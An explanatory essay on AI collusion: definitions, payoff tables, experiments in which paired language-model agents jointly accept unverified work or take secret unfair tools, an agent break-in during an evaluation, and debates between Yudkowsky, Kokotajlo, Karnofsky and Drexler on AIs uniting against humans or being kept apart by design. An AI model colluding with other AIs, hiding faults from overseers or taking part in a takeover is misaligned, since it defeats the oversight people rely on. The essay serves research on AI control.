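# Whether AI systems are assumed to collude more than their incentives warrant

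## What collusion means and three ways of assuming it

Collusion is joint action by agents that benefits them, harms a party they should serve or compete with, and depends on each expecting the others to take part. Economists have mostly studied it among firms that fix prices. It now matters for AI because developers let AI systems review each other's code and audit each other's records, and an operator whose reviewers cover for one another will trust work that it shouldn't. Writers on AI risk often treat many AI systems as one opponent, while people who design systems in which AIs check one another often treat the AIs as independent.

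Suppose two AI reviewers check the same software before a company releases it. The software has a fault, but neither reviewer reports it, and the release goes ahead. The company sees only two clean reviews, which could have several quite different explanations.

Collusion is one possible explanation for the two reviewers' silence. Both found the fault, each would lose something by reporting it, and each stays silent because it expects the other to stay silent. If either expected the other to report the fault, it would report it too.

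The silence could also be cooperation that the company wants. Perhaps the fault is already on a list of known problems that the reviewers have agreed to skip. Each still relies on the other, but nobody loses by it. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) treats collusion as cooperation that is itself socially undesirable. The line between collusion and acceptable cooperation is hard to find in practice. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list this among the open problems of policing AI agents, because the line shifts with the context and is difficult for detection algorithms to track.

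Or suppose the company lowers a reviewer's score for every false alarm, and each reviewer separately concludes that a report isn't worth the risk. This is parallel behaviour, in which agents act alike because each has its own reason to, regardless of what the others do.

Finally, both reviewers may have missed the fault. If they share training data or a design, they may also share a blind spot, which leads to a correlated failure. If each reviewer misses one fault in ten and their errors are independent, both will miss the same fault about once in a hundred times, but if their blind spots are identical, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed and the rate stays at one in ten.

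One way to tell these apart is to convince reviewer A that B is going to report. A colluding reviewer then reports the fault too, a reviewer that fears the false-alarm penalty stays silent, and a reviewer that never saw the fault has nothing to report. The remedies also differ, since using a different model may fix a shared blind spot but not a badly chosen penalty.

### What the incentives predict

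Suppose both reviewers have found the fault. The payoffs below are invented. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better for the reviewer. The company gives a bonus to a reviewer that is the only one to report a fault, and marks down a reviewer that stayed silent about a fault the other reported.

| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A reports** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

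A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Joint silence is not an equilibrium, because if B stays silent, A gets 3 for silence and 4 for reporting. The difference of 1 is A's incentive to defect, which is what an agent gains by breaking a joint plan while the others keep to it. Joint reporting is an equilibrium, because a reviewer that switched to silence on its own would drop from 1 to 0. Both reviewers would prefer 3 each to 1 each, but in a single round neither can safely stay silent. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

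Competition authorities create such dilemmas on purpose. Their leniency programmes offer immunity to the first cartel member to confess. Idowu and colleagues cite the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros by revealing a European price cartel. They propose a similar race to confess for AI agents.

The prediction depends on the payoffs, though. Without the bonus, a lone reporter gets 2 instead of 4, and joint silence becomes a Nash equilibrium alongside joint reporting. The incentives then permit collusion, but whether it happens depends on what each reviewer expects of the other. If the mark-down is also removed, a silent reviewer gets 2 when its colleague reports, so silence gives a higher payoff whatever the colleague does (3 against 2, or 2 against 1). Both reviewers will then keep quiet without needing any understanding between them.

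Repeated play can also make collusion possible. If the same two reviewers meet at every release, A gains 1 point by reporting today but loses 2 points in every later round if B responds by reporting from then on. Joint silence can then hold even under the original payoffs if each reviewer can see what the other did and has a high enough discount factor (the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's). Joint reporting also remains an equilibrium, so repetition alone doesn't make collusion likely.

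### Predicted, assumed and observed

People assume too much collusion if they assume more than we would predict from the agents' incentives or more than we observe when the agents run.

The two comparisons can give different results. Someone who expects the reviewers in the one-off game to hide the fault nine times in ten assumes far more collusion than the incentives predict. If the reviewers then do hide it nine times in ten, perhaps from a habit learned in training, that person forecast correctly for a bad reason. Both comparisons also require holding the agents, the situation and the meaning of "collusion" fixed, and published research makes it hard to keep that meaning fixed.

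### What studies count

Some researchers call behavior collusion only if it involves an agreement, or at least communication. Others count any joint breach of a rule, and a third group counts only behavior that harms the common objective.

In *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents do tasks and judge each other's work over ten episodes. An agent may accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log, but the log never fits through the message channel, so the rule requires rejection every time. *PROVE* counts an episode as collusive when both agents break this rule by accepting.

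Judged by the incentives, this is not collusion in the strict sense. A verdict adds 10 points to the reward when it matches the truth about the partner's work. If that work is correct with probability p, accepting adds 10p on average and rejecting adds 10(1 − p). The agents got about 87% of their tasks right, so accepting adds about 8.7 points and rejecting about 1.3, whatever verdict the partner gives. The reward therefore supports parallel behaviour, as in the version of the reviewers' game where each reviewer does better by staying silent whatever the other does. The oversight still failed, because the agents didn't check each other's work.

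Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, uses the same game and standard, but also records how each pair's joint acceptance began. A few pairs made an explicit agreement; one agent running on Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". For each model, Cahyono selected 15 pairs whose agents had started accepting each other's work. An explicit agreement came first in 5 of the Gemini pairs, 4 of the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pairs and none of the pairs running OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. All 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs therefore colluded by the standard of joint breach, but not by a standard that requires agreement.

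Cahyono also ran something close to the test of convincing A that B has changed its plans. With the reward switched off, Cahyono replaced one member of each GPT-6-Luna pair with a new agent and notified the remaining member. That member still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts, compared with 88% with its old partner. Most of the behaviour evidently did not depend on the old partner, though some of it may have.

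Definitions of collusion that require more than a breach often require secrecy. Both *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) define collusion as secret coordination against a designer's rules that benefits the colluders at others' expense. Both also include a tacit form without direct messages, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "tacit collusion" when agents converge on a strategy merely by observing each other's actions. Such convergence is collusion in the strict sense only if each agent's restraint depends on what it expects the others to do.

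*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion as communication followed by harmful action, and counts observing past actions as communication. The ideal version of the definition also requires that the agent would not have done the harm without the communication. Checking this means rerunning events with the messages removed, which is often impossible, so the working version drops the requirement. As a result, the working version cannot distinguish colluders from agents that communicated and then did the same harmful thing for their own reasons. Requiring visible agreement would not help much, because in one environment used to test the paper's detectors, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

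A 2023 definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, which Rose and colleagues restate and criticise, uses only payoffs. Behaviour is weakly collusive if it leaves every colluder better off and every victim worse off than under some baseline. It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both the baseline and the new behaviour are Nash equilibria. If the company counts as a player and joint reporting is the baseline, the reviewers' silence in the payoff table is weakly collusive, and removing the bonus makes it strongly collusive. Rose and colleagues doubt that language models have stable payoffs to compare. They cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in plainly harmed Hugging Face, but nobody could say clearly whether the agents ended up better off.

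*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines a group of two or more agents as collusive if its choices leave the team's score at least a set amount below the score in normal operation. Taken literally, this definition also covers a group that is merely bad at its job. The paper supplements it with a measure of how well the group does relative to the other agents and with a language model that rates the agents' messages for collusion. Across nineteen models, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and no instruction to misuse it. The pair's relative advantage rose in 58% of the models, though noise alone would produce a rise in about half. The message rating rose by a point or more, on a scale of 0 to 5, in 11%. In one message that the paper presents as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent proposes to "avoid duplicates and cover more ground", which sounds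 a lot like ordinary division of work.

Pricing researchers look for collusion in the market outcome. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) borrow a deliberately broad definition, in which learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without any human having designed them to. They compare prices with the Nash equilibrium of a single round. High prices alone don't show that each seller's restraint depends on the other's, so they also look for signs that their agents respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own.

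The main statistic in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) is how often an agent accepts a secret tool that the offer itself describes as unfair to other players. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. But agents accept before any joint action, and the tool works only if a second agent consents. DeepSeek-R1 accepted every offer of a private channel and ended up with a working alliance in 23% of cases.

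Even under a single definition of collusion, the rate depends on the unit counted. The untrained model in Luo and colleagues' study colluded in 65% of episodes, but every one of its ten-episode interactions settled into collusion, so the same runs can be reported as 65% or 100%. Comparing percentages across studies therefore can't establish that one model or setting is more collusive unless someone has first recounted the episodes by a common rule.

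### Forecast, worst case and habit of speech

The assumed quantity has its own ambiguity, because people who "assume the AIs collude" may be doing any of three things.

They may be forecasting that if both reviewers find the fault, both will probably hide it. Evidence about incentives and behaviour can show that the probability they assign to this is too high.

People who assume collusion may be making a worst-case assumption, which an engineer uses so that a design holds even if the assumption is true, however likely that is. An engineer who plans for colluding reviewers might have a person inspect a random sample of the files that both reviewers passed. The assumption could also appear in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If an experiment then found that such reviewers collude in one case out of a thousand,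 it would discredit a forecast of 90% but not the engineer's assumption, because the engineer never claimed that collusion was likely. A common error is to conclude that engineers expect collusion because their design assumes it. The fair complaint against a worst-case assumption is that the inspections cost money and the assumption may rule out a cheaper design that would have been safe enough. To support that complaint, a critic needs to estimate how likely collusion is and how much damage it would do.

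A speaker may also say "the AIs would hide it from us" because it is easier than listing the systems, without having a view on whether those systems would coordinate. "The AIs" can refer to a thousand instances of one model (an instance is one running copy, with its own context and memory) or to products of rival companies with opposed instructions. Used this way, the phrase makes no claim about collusion, so evidence about collusion rates can't refute it. It becomes a problem when a later step in the argument needs "the AIs" to share a plan, keep a secret or divide the gains, and the plural wording is the only support for that step.

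## The case that capable AIs would act together against humans

Several writers on AI risk argue that capable AIs would act together, which writing about "AIs" in the plural often just assumes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued this briefly in a 2022 online exchange with the engineer Eric Drexler, who had set out conditions under which people could use very capable AIs without those AIs colluding. In Yudkowsky's example, twenty entities are all much smarter than the people in charge of them, and each would do better if all twenty cooperated than if all twenty defected. The people may have set up a prisoner's dilemma and expect every entity to defect. But the entities don't share the people's preference for that outcome, and Yudkowsky thinks it is hubris to assume that they won't find a way to avoid it.

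Drexler wanted explicit assumptions and something close to a theorem before anyone dismissed his approach on these grounds. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He granted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences (AIs that far exceed people at nearly everything) would include a defector, but thought the harder question was which sets developers could actually reach with current training methods. He also found it plausible that weaker AIs would fail to cooperate, but asked how anyone could use them to stop a stronger AI from destroying the world six months later. Experiments on today's models are therefore weak evidence for or against his claim.

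Written out as premises, the argument of Yudkowsky and those who agree with him goes roughly like this:

1. Several AIs exist that are much more capable than people, and none of them cares about people for their own sake.
2. People can still hurt these AIs, for instance by shutting them down, or hold resources that the AIs want.
3. The AIs' goals differ but are not exact opposites, so some division of the gains would leave every AI better off than it is under human control.
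4. The AIs can make promises to one another and rely on them.
5. People cannot join those agreements as equals.
6. No AI gets more by siding with people than by keeping to the agreement.

If all six hold, the AIs have good reason to act together against people. This would be collusion in the strict sense, because each AI would take part only if it expected the others to.

### Different goals leave room for a deal

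Yudkowsky argued that AIs need neither loyalty nor shared values to act together, because nearly any two agents can gain something by cooperating. He was replying to the common hope that AIs whose goals conflict with people's will also have goals that conflict with each other's, and so will have no reason for loyalty. Another participant in the exchange, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, gave the example of two AIs that could both decide they would rather kill all humans and then flip a coin for the universe than give people more time to switch them both off.

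The payoffs below put numbers on the example, with AI 1's payoff first.

| Outcome | Unrelated goals | Exactly opposed goals |
|---|---|---|
| AI 1 controls everything | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| AI 2 controls everything | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| People switch both off | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The AIs win and flip a coin | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

The coin flip is worth half a point more to each AI than being switched off if their goals are unrelated, but nothing extra if their goals are exact opposites, such as making as many paperclips as possible and making as few as possible. Someone in the exchange asked why developers shouldn't then give some AIs goals opposed to the others'. Yudkowsky agreed that exact opposites might give at least one AI a reason to defect, but said that building such a pair would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training methods offer.

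The table shows that a joint gain exists, but the argument needs more than that. The two software reviewers also had a joint gain available, and in a single round neither could safely pursue it.

One critic in the exchange also objected to the row in which both AIs lose. He argued that one party, whether AI 1, AI 2 or people, will eventually control everything. On his view, people and AI 1 are initially as likely to ally against AI 2 as the two AIs are to ally against people, and any alliance ends once one partner can overpower the other. To answer him, Yudkowsky's side has to explain why the AIs would prefer each other as partners.

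### Why people would be left out

Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences could make deals with one another in which each models how the others reason and cooperates if it expects enough cooperation in return. He argues that people can't model a superintelligence well enough to tell whether it will keep its word, so it gains little by being trustworthy towards them, since they would treat it the same way if it were lying. He added that people who could tell wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of many AIs, because they could bargain with a single AI or build one that they knew would cooperate.

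That last point is a real difficulty for anyone who wants AIs to check one another, but it depends on treating insight into AIs as all or nothing. A company might be unable to tell whether an AI is trustworthy in general but still able to confirm that a software fault the AI reported exists.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022, last revised May 2025) lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what the human mind can. Item 34 describes a world of 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. Yudkowsky writes that the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is for the 20 to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. In item 35, he expects schemes for playing AIs off against each other to fail once the AIs can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. He concludes that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents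 can probably behave as a single agent".

Yudkowsky's example for item 35 resembles the two reviewers. One AI designs molecular machines and a second AI checks the designs. The designer's secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's is to fill it with paperclips. The designer doesn't know the checker's goal, but it can commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify the commitment, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design. For readers who distrust such commitments, Yudkowsky offers a cruder version in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design. A superhuman checker can see, as the people reading the design cannot, that this new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

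Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the point in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds for honesty, redesign themselves so that other AIs can see they are trustworthy, or jointly supervise building a third AI that represents them both. People would be poor partners in this because they couldn't tell an honest design for the third AI from one that would cheat them.

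All of these mechanisms are speculative. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), finds them plausible but thinks AIs would ally against humans even without them. Oligarchs who fear and hate each other still exploit the same population together. Ruthenis attributes this to how much and how fast the powerful can communicate with each other. They can complete many rounds of negotiation in the time a weaker party gets one, and each round gives them another chance to protect their interests at the weaker party's expense.

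He illustrates this with a member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want to colonise. The nations hate each other much more than they dislike the tribe, so the tribesman offers to help one trap the other in return for protection. The offer is sensible and the nation considers it honestly, but its diplomats meet the rival's diplomats many times before they next meet the tribe. In one of those meetings they hint at the tribe's hostility to win some minor point, which makes the rival more suspicious and the trap less valuable. After a few such exchanges, the rival knows about the scheme and makes a counter-offer better than anything the tribe could offer. The two nations then agree to cheat the tribe.

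One commenter on the post replied that industrial nations did meet pre-industrial tribes in this way, but the nations fought each other while the tribes picked sides. The story also depends on the rival having more to offer than the tribe. Fast communication helps two enemies find a bargain if there is one, but they can also use it to threaten each other.

### Ganging up as the obvious choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made an argument in June 2022 that requires much less of the AIs. It appeared in a comment under *Linkpost: Robin Hanson—Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a discussion of an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, who had called Yudkowsky's claim about coordination implausible. Kokotajlo thinks that even AIs no better at coordinating than people would more likely than not stage a coup once it had a high probability of success. The AIs might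 all want different things, but their goals would differ systematically from people's. "All the AIs against the humans" would then be a focal point, a choice that agents converge on without communicating because it stands out to all of them.

Kokotajlo draws his evidence from history. A tiger that attacks a child must be baffled when a whole band of hunter-gatherers risk their lives to attack it in return. Raiders who plunder one farming village don't expect thousands of farmers to spend years preparing a punitive expedition. European powers fought each other constantly but still divided much of the world between them; he cites the Opium Wars and the Boxer Rebellion. A Native American would have been badly wrong to expect that the European balance of power would protect his people too if they registered as a nation and signed treaties.

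These cases show that rivals can exclude a weaker party even while at war with each other. They don't show how often this happens, because Kokotajlo picked examples in which the weaker side lost. Some of the colonial record also looks more like parallel behaviour than collusion, since a power that wants land will take it whether or not its rivals take land elsewhere.

Kokotajlo then considers other coalitions that might form, such as one in which people and all but one of the AIs defeat the remaining AI. He asks whether the coalition would next remove another AI or the people. Because AIs would be gaining power quickly relative to people, he thinks the human members would eventually hinder their own side more than they helped it. Lying would become the best way to win human support, and an AI that doesn't have to spare civilians has an advantage in a war against other AIs. He therefore expects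 every AI faction to have human followers for a time, until the factions settle their conflict and dispose of the humans.

The AIs, though, should also worry about which of them would be removed after humans. An AI that expects to be next has a reason to oppose removing humans. Coalition theory has a formal test for whether an alliance's members would later turn on each other, but Kokotajlo's comment doesn't apply it to the alliance of AIs.

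Another participant in the thread accepted that AIs would become powerful but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition. He noted that humans had defeated horses, but horses hadn't built the humans or assigned each one to serve a particular horse. Kokotajlo answered with a story about Atlantis, an island that has the technology of ancient Greece when European explorers arrive in 1500. Religious law lets the Atlanteans use European tools but forbids them to learn foreign languages or understand European ideas. They hire and buy more and more European workers. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1, run nearly the whole economy and are much better with the weapons that both groups own. Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in charge.

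His conclusion about Atlantis is hard to dispute, but the Europeans in the story could take over piecemeal, with each family or company pursuing its own advantage. The story is a good argument that people could lose control to AIs that started out as their servants, but a much weaker argument that those AIs would coordinate to take it.

Kokotajlo also thinks there may never be rival factions, because the AIs may be copies of one model or products of very similar training. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined one to five companies, each running one to three of its smartest AIs in a million copies, so that roughly ten minds would decide almost everything. If he is right, far fewer parties have to agree, although this assumes that a million copies in different jobs behave as one party. He conceded in 2022 that developers might be able to keep AIs from coordinating, for example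 by training them to be bad at it or rewarding them strongly for defecting on each other, but he didn't expect this to happen by default.

### Why a balance of power might not help

In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that a balance of power among AIs doesn't help people if the AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them. He is responding to the objection that if many companies and governments have powerful AIs, the AIs might keep each other in check. If the AIs coordinate instead, the outcome depends on how many of them there are and what resources they have, compared with people.

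To illustrate how many AIs there could be, Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, enough for around 300 million copies to work for a year each. He puts that at 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, before the AIs earn any money to buy more hardware.

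Karnofsky explicitly assumes in this essay that AIs would unite, though people sometimes cite it as a case for expecting them to. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that coordinate to overthrow them, and then asks who would win. His only explanation of how the AIs would coordinate is a footnote, which suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other. The number of AIs is a threat to people only to the extent that the AIs are on the same side. If the 300 million copies split evenly, as many would defend people as attack them.

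A balance of power can also work well for AIs while leaving people unprotected. *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, expresses the hope that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), written partly in response to the book, raises the possibility that AIs would deal with one another under such checks while acting as an unchecked government towards humans. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that an AI could rob people without harming its reputation among other AIs, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his hens.

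In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a thousand AIs with a thousand strange goals are no better for people than one. They concede that if developers could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might strike a deal that secured a tenth of the universe for people, but they think developers are nowhere near that success rate. Their book tells the story of a single AI called Sable. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they say that factions would have made the story harder to write and that the number of AIs carrying out the plan doesn't really matter.

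The argument that AIs could crowd people out barely depends on collusion. A thousand AIs competing for land and energy could do it without colluding if they all ignored people. Refuting the forecast of collusion therefore wouldn't show that people would be safe. But collusion matters a great deal to a company that wants one AI to check another's work, because two AIs that care nothing for the company can still be useful if each gains by exposing the other.

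### Threats, promises and better offers

The case depends mostly on three of its premises: that people can threaten the AIs, that the AIs can keep promises to one another, and that no AI gains more by siding with people.

AIs with nothing to fear or gain from people would have no motive to act against them. The argument therefore applies to the period when people are strong enough to be worth removing but weak enough to be removed. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a period in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, which opens by stating that AIs smart enough to matter "likely collude". They compare the situation to a city of sociopaths nominally governed by a few children. The sociopaths begin in warring factions, which suits the children, but then the children ask them to complete a ritual that will make the children rulers forever. The ritual stands for AIs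 helping people build a superintelligence that wants what people want. If they succeed, those AIs never get another chance at the universe's resources, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to search hardest for ways to collude just before the work is finished. The AIs could also suspect that any lead they have over people is temporary, which would be another reason to act early.

The argument assumes that AIs can trust each other's promises both before they win and when they divide the gains. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that separately trained AIs can already send each other secret messages. But a secret channel doesn't make a promise binding, and in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiments DeepSeek-R1 seldom formed a working alliance through one. Defenders of the argument suggest that AIs wouldn't have to rely on promises alone if they could arrange for each of them to hold some bargaining power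 after a takeover. AIs might also act together without bargaining. Redwood Research's *AI swarms are starting to pose indirect…* (2026) warns that training agents to help other agents may make them comply with misaligned ones too.

The premise that no AI does better by siding with people is the easiest to attack, because people can make offers. Suppose twenty AIs plan a takeover that has a 90% chance of success and would give them equal shares of everything. Each expects 0.9/20, or 4.5%. If one report is enough to stop the plan, people only have to promise a single AI more than 4.5%, and the promise can be smaller if more AIs are involved, since each expects a smaller share. An AI that sees only a 50% chance of people keeping the promise would want more than 9%. These figures are invented, but the example illustrates how adding AIs to a plot can make it more fragile.

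Some researchers take the idea of paying AIs seriously. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals to give AIs money, or computing power for tasks they like, in exchange for evidence of their own misalignment or reports of other instances that misbehave. Such payments might tempt an AI that has little hope of a takeover, but they are tiny compared with 4.5% of everything.

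In the city Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, the children also pay informers, using a large chest of treasure. This works until the sociopaths can take the chest, after which the children can neither pay an informer nor protect one. Others who expect AIs to side with each other add that people probably wouldn't offer enough even if a large enough offer would save them. An AI that reports a plot may also be lying to get rid of a rival. If two AIs accuse each other, and the evidence is a technical design that no person understands, people have no good way to decide which one to pay.

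## The case that collusion is assumed too readily

Eric Drexler would rather arrange AI systems so that a plot is hard to start than reward informers for breaking up one that already exists. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that collusion among superintelligent "oracles", systems that only answer questions, would be fragile and easy to avoid. He restates the argument with some changes in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), where he mentions that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him around 1990 to publish the idea.

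Drexler grants that any of the oracles might give deceptive answers in pursuit of unintended goals, and that several might have an incentive to deceive people together. He assumes that developers can build systems this capable and can control what information each one receives. He argues that whether collusion succeeds depends on circumstances such as how many AIs have to take part. Developers choose most of those circumstances, and they have ordinary engineering reasons to make the choices that disrupt collusion. So people could combine untrustworthy oracles into a system whose answers they can trust.

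### Drexler's conditions

The 2025 version pairs six conditions that help collusion with six that disrupt it, and adds six design choices that produce the disrupting ones.

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number** | Few AIs | Many AIs | Several different systems compete to propose answers |
| **Defectors** | A partial plot is enough | One defector ruins the plot | Different critics check each answer, and any of them might expose a deception |
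| **Similarity** | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Proposers and critics have different and often opposed objectives |
| **Communication** | Any AI can message any other | Information flows through few, limited channels | Designers connect only the parts that need to exchange information |
| **Repetition** | Repeated decisions that the AIs can observe | One-off decisions, mostly hidden | A fixed model answers each question with no memory of earlier ones |
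| **Shared knowledge** | All the AIs know these circumstances, and know that the others do | The AIs lack shared knowledge of facts that matter to a plot | In training, each system gets information for its own task |

The effects of the first two rows depend on each other. Suppose every reviewer finds a software fault, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If one report is enough to stop the release, the chance of stopping it is 19% with two reviewers and 88% with twenty. If a majority of the twenty must report the fault, the chance of stopping the release is less than one in a million.

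When Drexler posted the argument online in 2022, one reader objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a larger circle can more easily gather enough support for a coup. But a coup needs only part of the circle, whereas hiding a fault from a company that acts on a single report requires every reviewer to stay silent. In 2019 Drexler wrote that the potential for collusion decreases as the number of actors grows, but in 2025 he wrote only that larger numbers can make collusion harder.

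Acting on a single report also means checking many false alarms. If each of the twenty reviewers independently objects to 5% of sound releases, 64% of those releases will draw at least one objection.

The 88% depends on the reviewers deciding independently. If all twenty are copies that reason identically, the company's chance of hearing about the fault falls back to 10%. Drexler therefore wants systems with different histories, some of which are assigned to criticize the others' work.

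He added the row on communication after 2019. Without a way to communicate, AIs can't agree on details that none of them could work out alone, such as which of several faults to hide. One-off decisions remove the threat of retaliation that can sustain joint silence, and if actions are hidden, a reviewer can't tell whether its partner kept quiet. One reader who defended Drexler's approach added that an AI given a single question with no context can't tell a test from real use, so it risks giving a deceptive answer to someone who already knows the right one.

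The last row matters because a reviewer that doesn't know whether other reviewers exist, or what their instructions are, has little basis for expecting them to stay silent.

Drexler also considers a much harder case, in which superintelligences infer a great deal about the world from very little, work out that others like them exist, and all conclude that they should cooperate. He replies that AIs this clever would also infer that systems unlike themselves exist, including some whose role is to judge them, and would correctly see collusion as risky or infeasible. This reply works only if the operators have built such critics, because an AI that correctly infers that its own copies are checking it might conclude that collusion is safe and feasible.

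By 2025 Drexler had extended the idea from answering questions to carrying out large projects. AI models would compete to propose plans, people would choose among the plans with advice from competing AIs, specialised agents would each carry out part of the work, and other systems would monitor it and report to people. He notes that human organisations already work in roughly this way. This is more ambitious than a panel of oracles, because agents that work on one project for months usually need to remember what they did and pass it on. That makes the rows on communication and repetition harder to satisfy.

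### Who has to prove what

Drexler complains that people rejected such designs without a proper argument. He cites Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who wrote in 2015 that concerns about collusion had led people to dismiss many otherwise promising approaches to controlling AI. Christiano added that he had seen no explicit argument whose assumptions he could assess.

In a reply to Yudkowsky collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler demands something like a theorem. The demand is logical, because anyone who rules out every design with several AIs on the grounds that the AIs will collude is claiming that they would collude in every possible arrangement. Drexler can refute that claim with a single arrangement in which they wouldn't. Describing one arrangement that fails doesn't show that all the others would fail too.

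This is right, but Drexler hasn't proved that any particular arrangement prevents collusion. He lists conditions that "tend to" disrupt it, which is enough to show that the general dismissal is premature. A company deciding whether to rely on twenty reviewers still needs evidence about those particular reviewers.

The researcher Adam Jermyn made a similar objection in the 2022 discussion. Researchers have to choose which approaches to pursue, so they need to know how likely each one is to work, as well as whether it can. Jermyn thought that copies of one model were reasonably likely to collude, and he knew of no way to prevent it. He also expected companies to deploy many models over the internet, where it is hard to limit communication. He pointed out that language models share a lot of knowledge because they train on much of the same text.

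Drexler answered that an operator should often treat several copies as a single source of information, so that twenty identical approvals count as one. He thinks some constraints work even on copies. If they can't communicate, they can't coordinate on anything that requires new shared knowledge, and without a common clock they can't time their actions together. An operator can also rerun a copy many times from a saved state, changing what it sees, to see whether its behaviour changes. For pairs of roles such as designer and tester, Drexler would use different models.

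He accepts that AIs will sometimes collude, and half of his list describes when. He also thinks diversity depends on engineers choosing it, which they will often have practical reasons to do.

### Large ensembles and two debaters

In a comment collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, AI safety researcher David A. Dalrymple (davidad) finds Drexler's arguments convincing but thinks that making collusion very unlikely takes large ensembles and nontrivial design. For two players without such constraints, he agrees with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the AIs become more superintelligent.

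Dalrymple's example of the two-player case is debate, a proposed safety method in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Debate satisfies some of Drexler's conditions, since the reward for winning sets the debaters against each other and one honest debater might expose the other. But there are only two debaters, they can see each other's moves, and they may be copies of the same model. If training has left them with goals other than winning, both could gain by misleading the judge together. Dalrymple doesn't say how many AIs would be enough, so a designer who accepts his view would know to use more of them but not how many.

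He also relies on a safeguard that doesn't require the AIs to distrust each other. Some programs search for a proof or a best solution by fixed rules, and an AI can speed up the search by suggesting where to look. The rules alone determine whether an answer is correct, so AIs that collude over the suggestions can slow the program down but can't make it accept a false answer. This protects people only on questions they can state precisely enough for such a program to check.

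### Property and the cost of a revolt

Drexler is advising people who design a system of AIs, but others doubt that AIs would unite against people even if nobody designed the system carefully. Robin Hanson, the economist who called Yudkowsky's claim about coordination implausible, expects AIs with different goals to trade and compete under shared property rules. A revolt would be hard to coordinate, because the rebels would have to find one another without anyone reporting them, agree on when to act, and trust each other to share the spoils.

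Matthew Barnett, another writer on the economics of AI, defended a similar view in an online exchange with researchers who expect misaligned AIs to disempower people. He argued that an AI has reason to seize the world only if it is vastly more powerful than everyone else combined, including the other AIs. Otherwise, an attempt is risky and compromise is usually the better choice. Barnett also thinks that people's weakness gives AIs less reason to attack them. If AIs can easily defeat people, then people are no threat to them, much as a minimum-wage worker is no threat to Jeff Bezos's position. He adds that AIs could become far richer than people by selling their work.

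Barnett adds that theft from people would weaken the property rules that protect AIs from each other. Societies could confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80, but younger people would then wonder whether they were next. AIs might see taking people's property in the same way, since newer models will one day make today's AIs obsolete too. He accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people do, but he doubts that a natural, unified coalition of AIs would form against all humans.

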